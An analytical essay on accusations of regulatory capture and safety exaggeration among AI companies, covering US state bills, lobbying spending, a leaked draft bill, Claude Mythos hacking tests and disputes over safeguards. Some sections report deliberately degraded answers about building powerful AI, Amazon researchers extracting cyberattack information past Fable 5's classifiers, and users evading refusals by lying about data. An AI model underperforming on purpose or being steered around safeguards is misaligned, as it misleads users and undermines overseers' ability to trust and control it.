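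Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's idea to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens society, while his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI suppliers, protected from start-ups and open source. He added that anyone who receives a salary or grants to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger too. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is American banking reform after 2008, which politicians presented as the end of banks that were too big to fail but which left the biggest banks bigger.

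Yandle's theory explains why a rule might pass, but it can't show that the rule is bad, since the Baptists may be right about drink. The theory also applies to Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI start-ups and benefits from light regulation. The firm also has sincere allies, such as programmers who believe in open-source software on principle.

### The dispute of October 2025

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay based on a speech, in his newsletter. Clark expected AI to keep improving quickly and was frightened by signs that models have "situational awareness", meaning roughly that they behave as if they know what and where they are. He wrote that his argument didn't depend on whether they were conscious, because the behaviour was a symptom of something complex that nobody could fully explain or predict.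 404 Media quotes his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". His practical advice was mild, that AI companies should be open about what they were building and listen to people's worries.

Sacks replied on X the next day with the accusation of fear-mongering that started the dispute. He also called Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem", as Pietsch reported. Clark told Bloomberg he found the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder, he said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and held "a slightly different view" in some.

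Amodei answered at more length on 21 October. He listed points of agreement with the administration, including a remark by Vice President JD Vance about maximising AI's benefits and minimising its harms. He noted that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. He also said harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

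The point about customers is decent, but it addresses only half of the accusation. Start-ups that build products on Claude are Anthropic's customers, but those that train their own models are its competitors, and a company could want many customers and no competitors. The exemption is a better reply because it covers both.

Sacks's claim about the "frenzy" is hard to support. By October 2025 Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but it had withheld full support from California's earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, and criticised New York's RAISE Act. Legislators wrote all three bills, and advocacy groups pushed for them. Sacks might reply that Anthropic created the atmosphere those legislators worked in, but that would be very hard to prove or disprove.

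### What would prove capture

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) partly because they thought scholars diagnosed capture too easily, often just by noticing that an industry had done well out of a rule. By their definition, the shift away from the public interest must be repeated or consistent, and it must come from the industry's own intent and action. Carpenter turns this into a standard of proof. An accuser must

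1. set out a benchmark of what the public interest requires, and be prepared to revise it if the evidence goes against it
2. show that policy has moved away from the benchmark and towards what the industry wants
3. show that the industry meant to bring about the move, and acted in ways that could plausibly have caused a good part of it.

Profiting from a rule does not by itself meet any of these conditions. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest maker of the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, supported international limits on them, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, and the ozone layer is recovering. DuPont may have acted entirely out of self-interest, but this was not capture, because the policy moved towards the public interest.

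Carpenter and Moss also distinguish capture that keeps competitors out from what Carpenter calls "corrosive" capture, in which an industry weakens the rules that apply to it. Accelerationists nearly always mean the first kind.

The hardest part of applying this test to AI is choosing a benchmark, because the two sides disagree about how dangerous the technology is. LeCun, who thinks extinction risk is negligible, would see almost any regulatory burden as a departure from the public interest. A less partisan benchmark is the June 2025 report that a group of academics wrote for California's governor after he vetoed SB 1047. It recommended that developers disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, that outsiders assess the models, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Anyone who disagrees with it can propose another benchmark and apply the same test.

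### Who lobbied for what

The table covers the main fights in the United States. Compute means the number of calculations used to train a model, and 10²⁶ calculations was roughly the scale of the largest training runs at the time of the first bill.

| Measure | Companies it covers | For it | Against it, or for a weaker version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024: safety plans, shutdown ability, liability | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100M to train | Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz; Anthropic before the amendments | Governor vetoed it |
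| SB 53, California, 2025: published safety frameworks, incident reports | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only above $500M in revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI wanted federal or EU compliance to count instead; Andreessen Horowitz objected to state laws of this kind | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025: safety plans, incident reports, fines | At first, developers that had spent over $100M on training; now those with over $500M in revenue | Anthropic and OpenAI, when the governor signed it | The AI Alliance, which includes Meta; investors' super PAC; Anthropic criticised an earlier text | Takes effect January 2027 |
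| Moratorium on state AI rules, US Congress, 2025 | Would have relieved companies of all sizes | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI sought relief from state rules | Anthropic | Failed twice |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill, 2026: outside evaluators, power to block models | Framework behind it: 10²⁵ operations plus $500M in AI revenue or $1B in R&D | Anthropic | Safety advocates, who call it too weak | Anthropic has promised revisions |

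A start-up with $20 million in revenue would have no duties under the main parts of SB 53 or the amended RAISE Act, contrary to the accelerationist claim that the leading company asks for rules that catch small ones. Anthropic praised the exemption for small firms when it endorsed SB 53. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that American bills generally set higher thresholds than the EU, which can also designate smaller models individually. A company trying to burden start-ups would have campaigned for something closer to the European system.

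Anthropic's June 2026 framework sets its compute threshold at the EU's level, a tenth of California's (Quartz, 2026). But it applies only to developers that also have large revenue or spend $1 billion on research and development. The spending test would cover a rich new laboratory with nothing to sell yet, which Anthropic might want to slow down more than any other rival. Such a laboratory could also build a dangerous model while reporting no revenue, so the test makes sense on safety grounds too.

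Accelerationists can still argue that the exemptions are temporary, and that a legislature that has created an AI office will later lower the threshold, though so far the thresholds have mostly risen. They can also argue that start-ups depend on open models from companies like Meta, so a burden on Meta indirectly affects them. This was a reasonable worry about SB 1047, which held developers responsible for some uses of modified copies, but SB 53 mainly requires companies to publish documents and report incidents, which open-source developers can do.

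The fixed costs of compliance also weaken the claim that Anthropic is the company that gains. If the largest company can bear those costs most easily, a law that covers only very large companies favours Google over Anthropic.

### Pressure to make the rules weaker

Nearly all the successful pressure in this record loosened the rules, whereas accelerationists describe pressure to tighten them. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote to SB 1047's sponsor asking him to stop the state from penalising companies before a catastrophe had happened and to hold them responsible for actual harm instead. The legislature removed much of the enforcement before harm and dropped plans for a new state agency. Amodei then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain. Before SB 53 passed, it lost a requirement for yearly outside audits starting in 2030, which took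 it further from the academics' benchmark.

New York's law changed more. The legislature's version of the RAISE Act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. After technology companies lobbied against it, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature accept amendments that were modelled on SB 53 and cut the maximum to $1 million. Clark had complained in June 2025 that the fines were a risk to smaller companies. Alex Bores, the state legislator who sponsored the bill, replied that it didn't apply to smaller companies. Someone trying to crush small rivals would be unlikely to raise Clark's objection, but it is convenient for a big company that would prefer a smaller fine.

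In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times and proposed federal transparency rules instead. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he supported his case with an internal evaluation of Anthropic's newest model. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and a second attempt later that year also failed. NOTUS attributes both failures to bipartisan opposition.

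OpenAI, whose chief executive Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, later backed SB 3444 in Illinois. Fortune (2026) describes the bill as exempting frontier developers from liability when their AI kills or seriously injures 100 or more people or does over $1 billion in property damage. Anthropic backed an opposing bill. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to keep general-purpose models such as its own from counting as "high-risk" under the AI Act, while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation.

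### The leaked draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson saying the bill represented the proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June.

The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and that it would first have to convince a federal court. Independent evaluators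 would inspect the companies and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Safety advocates compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, gives the fullest criticism:

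- Evaluators could certify themselves, without any licence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or to the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the text doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model available.
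- The bill would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois, and would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need another act of Congress.

Hashim thinks the draft's provisions on security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research are better than FRONTIER's. FRONTIER also overrides state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that FRONTIER's June draft would override them for three years, and that a safety group thought the plan did too little. So the bill that critics now use as a standard was itself a compromise.

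The draft is bad evidence for Sacks's accusation. Anthropic asked for cheap auditors and a regulator with hardly any power, whereas a company that wanted to burden its rivals would ask for expensive, licensed auditors and a regulator with wide powers, as the eastern coal producers asked for scrubbers. The clause about harm to the developer is more like the scrubber clause, because it is easier to explain as protection for AI companies than for the public.

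In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces and disputes a long defense of the draft by Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what the company's framework would look like as a bill, and that the casualty threshold came from California law. He added that some members of Congress won't vote for AI rules unless the law limits regulation somewhere. He wanted courts to guard against abuse of the power to halt a model, but conceded that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He promised to rewrite the section on state laws to match the framework better.

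The fear of abuse has some basis. Mowshowitz, who is harsh about the bill, says the government had already blocked one of Anthropic's models, Fable 5, in a "terrible ad hoc fashion". After that experience, even a developer that cared only about safety might want a judge involved. Mowshowitz answers that a dangerous model needs to come down before the argument starts, and he thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of this. He seems right that the block should come first. A judge could review an emergency block within days, which would protect the company from political revenge without leaving the model in use in the meantime.

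Anthropic's public and private positions also differ awkwardly. In June, according to Quartz, the company wanted state rules to stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous. The leaked draft would have overridden those rules in exchange for a law that many safety advocates considered weaker than a bill already before Congress.

### What the companies spent

American companies have to report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, compared with about $6.5 million for Google and $5 million for Microsoft, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, Digi.no's Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article. Meta spent $5.99 million in the second quarter alone, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026), and $5.9 million in the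 third, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, puts combined third-quarter lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. POGO must be counting more broadly than Stan, whose second-quarter figures for the three companies add up to only $4.42 million. The spending is rising fast, but lobbying reports are poor evidence of capture because they list the subjects a company lobbied on but not the positions it took. Anthropic's and OpenAI's subjects included copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, and much of the money may therefore have had nothing to do with safety.

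Election spending shows the sides more clearly. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, wants a single national framework in place of state rules. Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $12.5 million in 2025. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were also major donors. Bloomberg's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported that the next filing showed another $25 million from the two investors.

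Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026, and another $20 million in July, to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safety rules. Other donors had given more than Anthropic. The group said at the end of June that it had raised over $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). But Citation Needed, which tracks political spending by technology companies, notes that the law doesn't require the group to name its donors, so outsiders can't tell how much came from Anthropic's employees or investors. Leading the Future's money is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The Intercept, says that the super PAC routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware.

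The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who was running for Congress. Of the $50.7 million they spent in the primaries, $21.3 million went to supporting or opposing him, and he lost. The industry's most expensive target was a politician who had written an AI safety law, which may discourage others from writing one. David Sacks has also backed a group that plans to score members of Congress on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose whom to support or oppose, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

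An accuser needs evidence that the money worked, and the November elections provided little. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, estimates that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together spent $250 million. Their candidates won safe races, but most of the money they spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, adds that most of the Republicans they supported lost. Election results can't rule out that lawmakers still avoid regulating AI because they fear the spending.

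The Campaign Legal Center, another watchdog, treats both networks as one problem. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), it counts over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors, and argues that this much money drowns out ordinary voters whatever the donors want. That is a serious complaint about money in politics, but it differs from the accelerationists' complaint, since their own side gave a large share of the money.

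### Which explanation fits

There are three possible explanations for this behaviour. The companies may want rules that keep rivals out, they may sincerely want more safety, or they may warn of danger in public while trying to weaken the rules that would apply to them. The ratings below are judgements, and someone else might change a few of them.

| Conduct | Keeping rivals out | Sincere advocacy | Weakening rules on itself |
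|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive proposes government licences for powerful AI, 2023 | Fits well | Fits well | Fits badly |
| Anthropic asks for less enforcement in SB 1047, 2024 | Fits badly | Fits in part | Fits well |
| Anthropic opposes the moratorium, 2025 | Fits well | Fits well | Fits badly |
| Anthropic endorses SB 53, with its exemption for small firms, 2025 | Fits badly | Fits well | Fits in part |
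| OpenAI backs the liability shield in Illinois, 2026 | Fits badly | Fits badly | Fits well |
| Anthropic circulates its draft federal bill, 2026 | Fits badly | Fits in part | Fits well |

Altman's proposal for licences is the accelerationists' best example of regulatory capture. Licensing is the classic way to keep newcomers out of a trade, and he proposed it to a Senate committee when OpenAI led the market. But he also said that the rules shouldn't burden small companies, and Congress never created the licences. By May 2025 he had stopped asking for them, and he told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

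OpenAI's later conduct best fits the explanation about weakening rules. Anthropic's record is mixed. It clashed with the White House by opposing the moratorium and has spent money supporting candidates who want stricter rules, but it has also asked more than once for weaker enforcement against companies like itself. Some of those requests may have been sincere attempts to get a bill passed, since SB 1047 failed and SB 53 passed. A company can also believe in regulation but resist giving a particular regulator the power to shut down its product.

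Carpenter's standard therefore doesn't support Sacks's accusation. Policy has not moved towards rules that small companies can't afford, and Anthropic mostly asked for the opposite. The RAISE Act comes closer to meeting the standard, but as a case of corrosive capture. The legislature's version provides a benchmark, the final version was closer to what the industry wanted, and the industry had lobbied for the change. But the governor may have had other reasons, such as wanting the two biggest technology states to have matching laws, and one law is not the repeated pattern that Carpenter and Moss require. The campaign for a moratorium, which several of Anthropic's accusers supported, was an attempt to weaken regulation on a much larger scale, but it failed, so it wasn't capture by this standard either.

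Internal documents would be the best evidence of motive. Sacks would be right, regardless of the exemptions, if Anthropic's staff had estimated what a bill would cost competitors and chosen clauses to increase that cost, and wrong if they had argued for rules they expected to cost Anthropic more than its rivals. Such documents usually surface only in lawsuits or leaks, but legislators' offices already hold the amendments that companies suggest. Publishing those would show what each company asked for in private.

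One such request may already exist. Newsquawk (2026) relayed a report that senators from both parties were close to proposing an AI bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. It matters a great deal whether Anthropic found the bill too weak or too strict.

The economic half of the accusation can be tested after January 2027, when New York's law takes effect. If the rules keep newcomers out, investment in new model developers should fall relative to other software start-ups, and growing companies should try to stay just below $500 million in revenue. Anthropic's revised bill will provide an earlier test. The company has said states should keep a role in setting standards for evaluators, and it could write that into the bill, along with licences for evaluators and a power to block a model before arguing the case in court. Those changes would burden Anthropic without affecting small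 start-ups.

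## AI companies that accuse each other

Sam Altman's complaint about Anthropic's "fear-based marketing" resembles the accelerationists' charge, but Altman sells a competing product, which makes him unusually well informed. OpenAI's engineers train similar models, build similar filters and know how they fail, so they can spot an empty claim that a journalist or legislator would miss. They may also have private information from running the same tests on their own models, hiring a competitor's former staff or negotiating with the same customer. But OpenAI stands to win customers, recruits and influence if people stop believing Anthropic, even if Anthropic is telling the truth.

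Rival AI companies make two opposite accusations. One is that a competitor exaggerates its product's danger to sell it. The other is that a competitor's safeguards are for show, which would make the product more dangerous than the company admits. Evidence against the first accusation can make the second more serious. If a test shows that an AI model can break into computer networks, its developer wasn't exaggerating, and any hole in its safeguards matters much more. In 2026 Anthropic faced both kinds of doubt within three months, over the same family of models.

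### What Anthropic claimed and withheld

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose hacking abilities later helped persuade Representative Trahan to support a federal bill. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, nearly all of them without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

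Anthropic described three security problems that developers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. The third was in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, where Mythos had combined several flaws to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user account.

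Anthropic withheld the model from the public, along with the details of flaws that developers had not yet fixed. For many of these flaws, it published a cryptographic hash of the description, a short code that nobody could in practice produce from a different text. When Anthropic publishes the full description of a flaw, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had the description in April. This is a good defence against the suspicion that it would invent discoveries later, but a hash can't show how serious a flaw is.

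Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations received access to repair their own software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

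### Altman's bomb shelter

Altman made his accusation in Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026), a podcast episode with him and his co-founder Greg Brockman, released two weeks later. He compared Anthropic's approach to telling people you have built a bomb and then selling them a bomb shelter. He also conceded that some of the safety concerns were legitimate.

The comparison is unfair in one way, since Anthropic initially gave away most of the access through credits. But credits cost a company less than their face value, and they introduce large customers to an expensive product. The restriction also created demand. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. In early June the company extended access to about 150 more organisations.

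This shows that Anthropic benefited from the warning, just as someone who sells bomb shelters benefits from fear of bombs. Whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger depends on what the model could do.

### What outside testers found

The most useful independent evidence is *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute first gave Mythos "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

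Such exercises test one skill at a time, so the institute had also built a simulated attack on a company's network, called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

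The simulation was easier than a real attack. The testers had given Mythos access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. Mythos failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but it couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended one.

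A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three, and outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Anthropic was therefore right that Mythos was dangerously good at hacking compared with earlier models. The evidence that it was a sudden jump is weaker. The institute noted that AI's hacking skills were already improving rapidly, and Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, got halfway through the same attack on average.

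### OpenAI's own restrictions

Altman's charge would be stronger if OpenAI had given everybody a comparable hacking tool. Instead, it split its products in much the same way.

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, for about 50 organisations | GPT-5.5, for the public, with guardrails |
| May | | GPT-5.5-Cyber, with fewer guardrails, for vetted defenders |
| June | Fable 5, for the public, with guardrails; Mythos 5, for vetted partners; both offline after three days | Updated GPT-5.5-Cyber |
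| July | Fable 5 returns with more guardrails | GPT-5.6, for the public, after a limited preview |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced the restricted version, meant for people who protect critical infrastructure, on 7 May, sixteen days after the podcast. A source familiar with the model considered it roughly level with Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), though Mythos was narrowly ahead on one major test. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the June update scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5.

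If Anthropic had invented the danger, OpenAI would have had no reason to vet its own users. But the table also supports a better criticism than Altman's. In April, OpenAI publicly released a guarded model that, according to Axios, was nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. Either OpenAI took too large a risk, or a company with good enough guardrails didn't need to withhold such a model altogether. In the second case, Anthropic's decision reflected its unfinished safeguards as much as the power of Mythos. Anthropic had more or less admitted this in April, when it said it needed better safeguards before it could offer such models widely.

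### Release, suspension and return

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced the public version, Fable 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that the classifiers would sometimes block harmless questions.

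Anthropic released Fable 5 two months after such a grave warning and, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. The timing looks suspicious, although Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release models of this class once the safeguards were ready. The ability that had caused the alarm also stayed restricted: Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos that Anthropic had blocked from cybersecurity tasks. Still, the share sale gave Anthropic a reason to hurry, so the safeguards deserve close scrutiny.

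Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break its model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use the model as if it had none. It also disclosed that the AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. A company whose safeguards were only for show would probably have left that out.

*Fable's Return and Fallout*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Amazon researchers soon used Fable 5, despite its safeguards, to obtain information about how to carry out a cyberattack. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June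 after Anthropic added guardrails, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Amazon's finding deserves more weight than a typical rival's complaint. Amazon makes its own models, but it has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and sells access to Claude, so it had good reason not to embarrass the company. The finding doesn't contradict the 1,000 hours of testing, because someone can get one dangerous answer out of a model without defeating all its safeguards.

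Anthropic replied that any sufficiently capable model, including Opus 4.8 and models from other companies, could have found the same flaw and written code to exploit it. That may be true, and finding one flaw is much easier than what Mythos did in April. Still, Altman could have criticized Anthropic for stressing how exceptional its models were when it announced them, but how ordinary this result was when the government objected.

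He could also have asked about a safeguard that protects Anthropic's business. Fable 5's classifiers look for attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. DeepLearning.AI also reports that the model gave deliberately worse answers about how to build powerful AI. Anthropic says it blocks distillation because copies could spread without any safeguards. This is a real concern, but a company that didn't care about safety would block distillation too.

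### Finding flaws and fixing them

Project Glasswing was supposed to give defenders a head start, so its value depends on repairing flaws before attackers exploit them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 2 June, but that figure doesn't show how many had been repaired. In April, Anthropic had promised to report publicly within 90 days on what the project had fixed, as far as it could disclose this.

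Repairs could lag far behind discoveries because thousands of valid reports overwhelm the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers. Or many of the reports could be trivial or wrong, in which case Anthropic's large number would be misleading. Independent experts could find out by reviewing a random sample of the unfixed reports and counting how many describe a flaw that an attacker could use.

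Either problem would undermine Anthropic's hope of giving defenders a "durable advantage". But the first would strengthen the case for withholding Mythos from the public, because anyone with a similar tool could still exploit thousands of real flaws.

Altman was therefore mostly wrong about the danger, as his own company's behaviour helps show. He was right that Anthropic profited from the alarm and that the restriction made Mythos more desirable, but no public evidence shows that Anthropic withheld the model to create demand.

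### GPT-2, seven years earlier

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. Newspapers called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and many researchers mocked the decision as a publicity stunt. OpenAI's research director at the time was Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and its policy director was Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder.

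OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), in November. Holding back the full model after August achieved very little. By November, two graduate students at Brown University had built and published their own copy. OpenAI's *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019) reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. It also cited a survey by Cornell University researchers in which people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the August version.

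The people who mocked OpenAI for withholding GPT-2 were right that the company was too cautious, but they had weak grounds for calling the decision insincere. OpenAI had said publicly that it wasn't sure the decision was right, and that it wanted researchers to start discussing when to withhold a model.

People who cite GPT-2 against Mythos are comparing two cases with very different evidence. In 2019 OpenAI could show text samples and a list of possible harms. In 2026 Anthropic could point to flaws that developers had confirmed by fixing them, and a government institute had watched the model take over a simulated network. The two cases are more alike in how briefly the restriction mattered. Students copied GPT-2 within six months, and OpenAI had a model close to Mythos within about a month.

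### "Safety theater" at the Pentagon

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the opposite accusation against OpenAI. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic's talks with the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) had collapsed, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the department's classified systems. Within hours, Amodei wrote to Anthropic's staff that the deal was "safety theater". The Information obtained the memo and published it on 4 March (*Anthropic CEO Memo*, 2026). Amodei also called Altman's public statements "straight up lies", according to *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026).

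The memo is real, since Amodei apologised for it the next day. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* quotes the memo's argument at length. OpenAI was relying partly on technical safeguards that would stop its models from doing forbidden work. Amodei judged such safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He wrote that a model can't tell whether a human will approve its decision, whether the data it is analysing belongs to Americans, or how somebody obtained it. A user can often get round a refusal by lying to the model about the data.

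OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) also accuses other AI companies of having reduced or removed their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. It claims that OpenAI's deal has more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's. OpenAI would run the models on its own cloud systems, update its classifiers and keep staff with security clearance involved. These measures are a reasonable answer to part of Amodei's argument, because a person with clearance may be able to see what the model can't.

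OpenAI also published some of the contract's wording, so outsiders can check parts of the dispute. The contract lets the department use the models for "all lawful purposes". It forbids using them to direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Amodei objected that the defence secretary could change that policy unilaterally. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. The published text only partly supports this reply, since it gives a date for the directive on testing such weapons but not for the policy on human control.

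OpenAI also argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, which a cloud-only deal rules out. But a weapon with a reliable data link might not need to carry the model.

The original wording on surveillance barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI and the department added an explicit ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI presented this as a clarification, although Altman admitted the original deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". The amendment came before the memo leaked, so it wasn't a response to Amodei, but it suggests the first version had a gap similar to the one that had worried him. Lawyers told the Financial Times that words like "deliberate" still leave room for surveillance that the government calls incidental.

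Amodei's percentages deserve much less weight than his reasons. An OpenAI official said on 4 March that the terms of the safeguards were still under negotiation, so Amodei had put a number on something that wasn't final. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he apologised for the memo's tone, called it out of date and said that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". He didn't say which of the technical points he had abandoned. The memo was private, which makes it better evidence of what he believed than a press release. But he was writing to over 2,000 employees on a terrible day for his company, and he said he wanted to stop OpenAI's staff from accepting Altman's account.

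### The missing report on Grok 4

In July 2025, staff at two of Elon Musk's competitors criticized his company xAI for releasing its most powerful model, Grok 4, without a system card. Musk had been warning since 2014 that AI threatens humanity's existence, and in May 2024 xAI had joined other companies in promising to be open about their models' capabilities and risks. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) quotes Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who called the omission "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly.

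Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek usually publish such documents, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. He also criticised Grok's "companion mode" for amplifying the worst problems of emotional dependence on chatbots.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Futurism quotes Marks as saying that xAI had launched the model "without any documentation" of its testing. That was true even if xAI had run the tests. In August, about six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card for Grok 4 with results from tests of dangerous knowledge. The criticism may have led xAI to publish sooner, or xAI may have been planning to publish anyway.

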